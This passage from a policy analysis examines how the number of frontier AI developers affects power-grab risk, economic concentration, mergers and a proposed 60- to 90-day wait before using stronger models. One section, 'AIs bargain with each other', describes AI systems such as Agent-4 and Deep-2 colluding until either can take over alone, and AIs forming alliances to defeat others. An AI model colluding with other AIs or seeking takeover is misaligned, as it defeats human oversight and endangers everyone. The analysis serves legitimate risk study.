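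More developers also mean more people who might try to seize power. If each developer's leaders had a 2% chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 6% with three developers and 18% with ten. Ten would be safer only if each attempt were less than a third as likely to succeed as it would be with three. That is plausible if the other developers have comparable AIs and want to stop the attempt, but much less so if the developer attempting it has most of the compute. The way compute is divided may therefore matter more for this risk than the number of developers.

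A small group could also gain power without a coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores an unlikely but severe outcome in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. A moderate change in the number of developers would not alter this conclusion. If AI did nearly all the work and five companies owned it, most people might have as little bargaining power as they would if one company owned it. However, competition between the five would lower the price of AI, leaving more of the benefits to everyone else.

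### AIs bargain with each other

A bargain between AIs needs at least two that are strong enough to hurt or help each other, so it depends on the total number of leading developers, including foreign ones. AI 2027 has only one leading American company, but that company's AI can still make a deal with the AI of DeepCent, a Chinese company. Adding American companies would change which AIs took part, but a deal doesn't require them.

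The size of a strong AI's lead determines whether it has reason to bargain. In Veld's story for the AI Futures Project, Agent-4 and Deep-2 would each prefer to cooperate only until it could take over alone, and they keep their agreement because neither can. If Deep-2 had been far ahead, it would have had little reason to share anything with Agent-4.

Compute shares affect the terms of a deal between AIs, since an AI with more chips has more to offer and more to threaten with. A merger of developers can remove one party, but a deal is still possible if the merged project has a foreign rival.

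Having more AIs makes some plots harder and others easier. With ten AIs instead of two, more of them could report a plot or break a general agreement, so a deal among all ten would be difficult to enforce. But many more alliances are possible, since ten AIs form 45 pairs instead of one, and three of the ten might be enough to defeat the rest.

### The government should merge projects

This recommendation depends on all four parts of concentration. A merger helps most when several developers have small leads and similar amounts of compute, because racing is then most intense and pooling chips makes the most difference. If one company is already a year ahead, merging the others into it reduces racing much less.

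Armstrong and colleagues think the most helpful way to reduce the number of competitors is to encourage teams to merge. In their fierce public race, merging five teams into two would lower the risk of disaster from 83% to 67%, which is a poor result for such a drastic policy. Reducing enmity can do more. With five teams and µ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 would also bring the risk to about 67%.

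The model with separate compute for each lab supports a merger less than it seems to. The fall from 75% to 53% comes from removing one lab and its chips, but merged labs would keep those chips and could use them to go faster. The version by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is closer to a real merger because it keeps total resources fixed, and in that version, consolidation improves welfare in some circumstances.

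Both models also include alternatives to a merger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a common limit on research cuts the risk with three labs from 75% to 6%, much more than removing one lab would. The limit is severe enough to stretch takeoff from 18 months to 69. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that a public project that put safety first could make private companies more careful as well, so the risk could fall even with an additional developer.

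As with Aschenbrenner's project, a government strong enough to merge the labs could probably enforce a common limit on them instead. People most worried about concentrated power have a further reason to try the limit before a merger.

### A 60- to 90-day wait with three developers and with ten

In November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger AI model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the period. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

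*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's latest model to estimate the effects of 60-day and 14-day waits. In both cases, the delay to superintelligence is longer than the wait itself: about four months in total for the 60-day wait and 37 days for the 14-day wait. The delays aren't longer still because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

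The number of developers matters a lot if only the leader waits. In the example with lags spread over a year, the leader's average lead is four months with three developers and 1.2 months, or about 37 days, with ten. A 60-day wait would therefore use up the average lead with three developers, and even Anthropic's 14-day wait would do so with ten. With ten developers, a 60-day wait would leave the leader almost three months behind where its closest rival would otherwise have been.

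A law that applied to every developer would mostly solve this problem, whether there were three or ten. They would all lose about the same amount of time, so none would fall behind by obeying. But the law would have to be worded correctly. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) says that Anthropic's own version covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". If a law used the same test, a follower whose model only matched the leader's might not have to wait.

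If the leader finishes a model on 1 March and has to wait 60 days before using it, a rival that finishes an equally good model on 31 March could start using its own at once, a month before the leader. Assuming the same spread of lags, at least one rival would be within 60 days of the leader about 30% of the time with three developers and 80% of the time with ten. A fixed capability threshold that applied to every developer would avoid this problem.

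Enforcement is also harder with ten developers because, as with Plan A, each extra developer might cheat. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees, which could catch some violations, but ten companies would need many more qualified evaluators than three. A company waiting for approval of its own model could also do its research with a rival's newest approved model, and with ten developers a recent one would usually be available.

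A single US law could cover the three leading American companies, but a group of ten would probably include Chinese companies beyond its reach. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that a one-month slowdown needs only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate, because the US would keep its lead over China. A reply points out that an OpenAI model had first beaten the score of Moonshot's best model six months before Moonshot released it in October. A lead of that size would easily outlast a one-month slowdown.

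The US lead over China would barely cover Amodei's full proposal. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is more than the US lead allows, however few American developers there are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the lead is big enough for reasonable precautions. These views are compatible if a few extra months of safety work are worth having but far from enough. In that case, a law covering three American developers would be a useful start, and a longer slowdown would need China's agreement.
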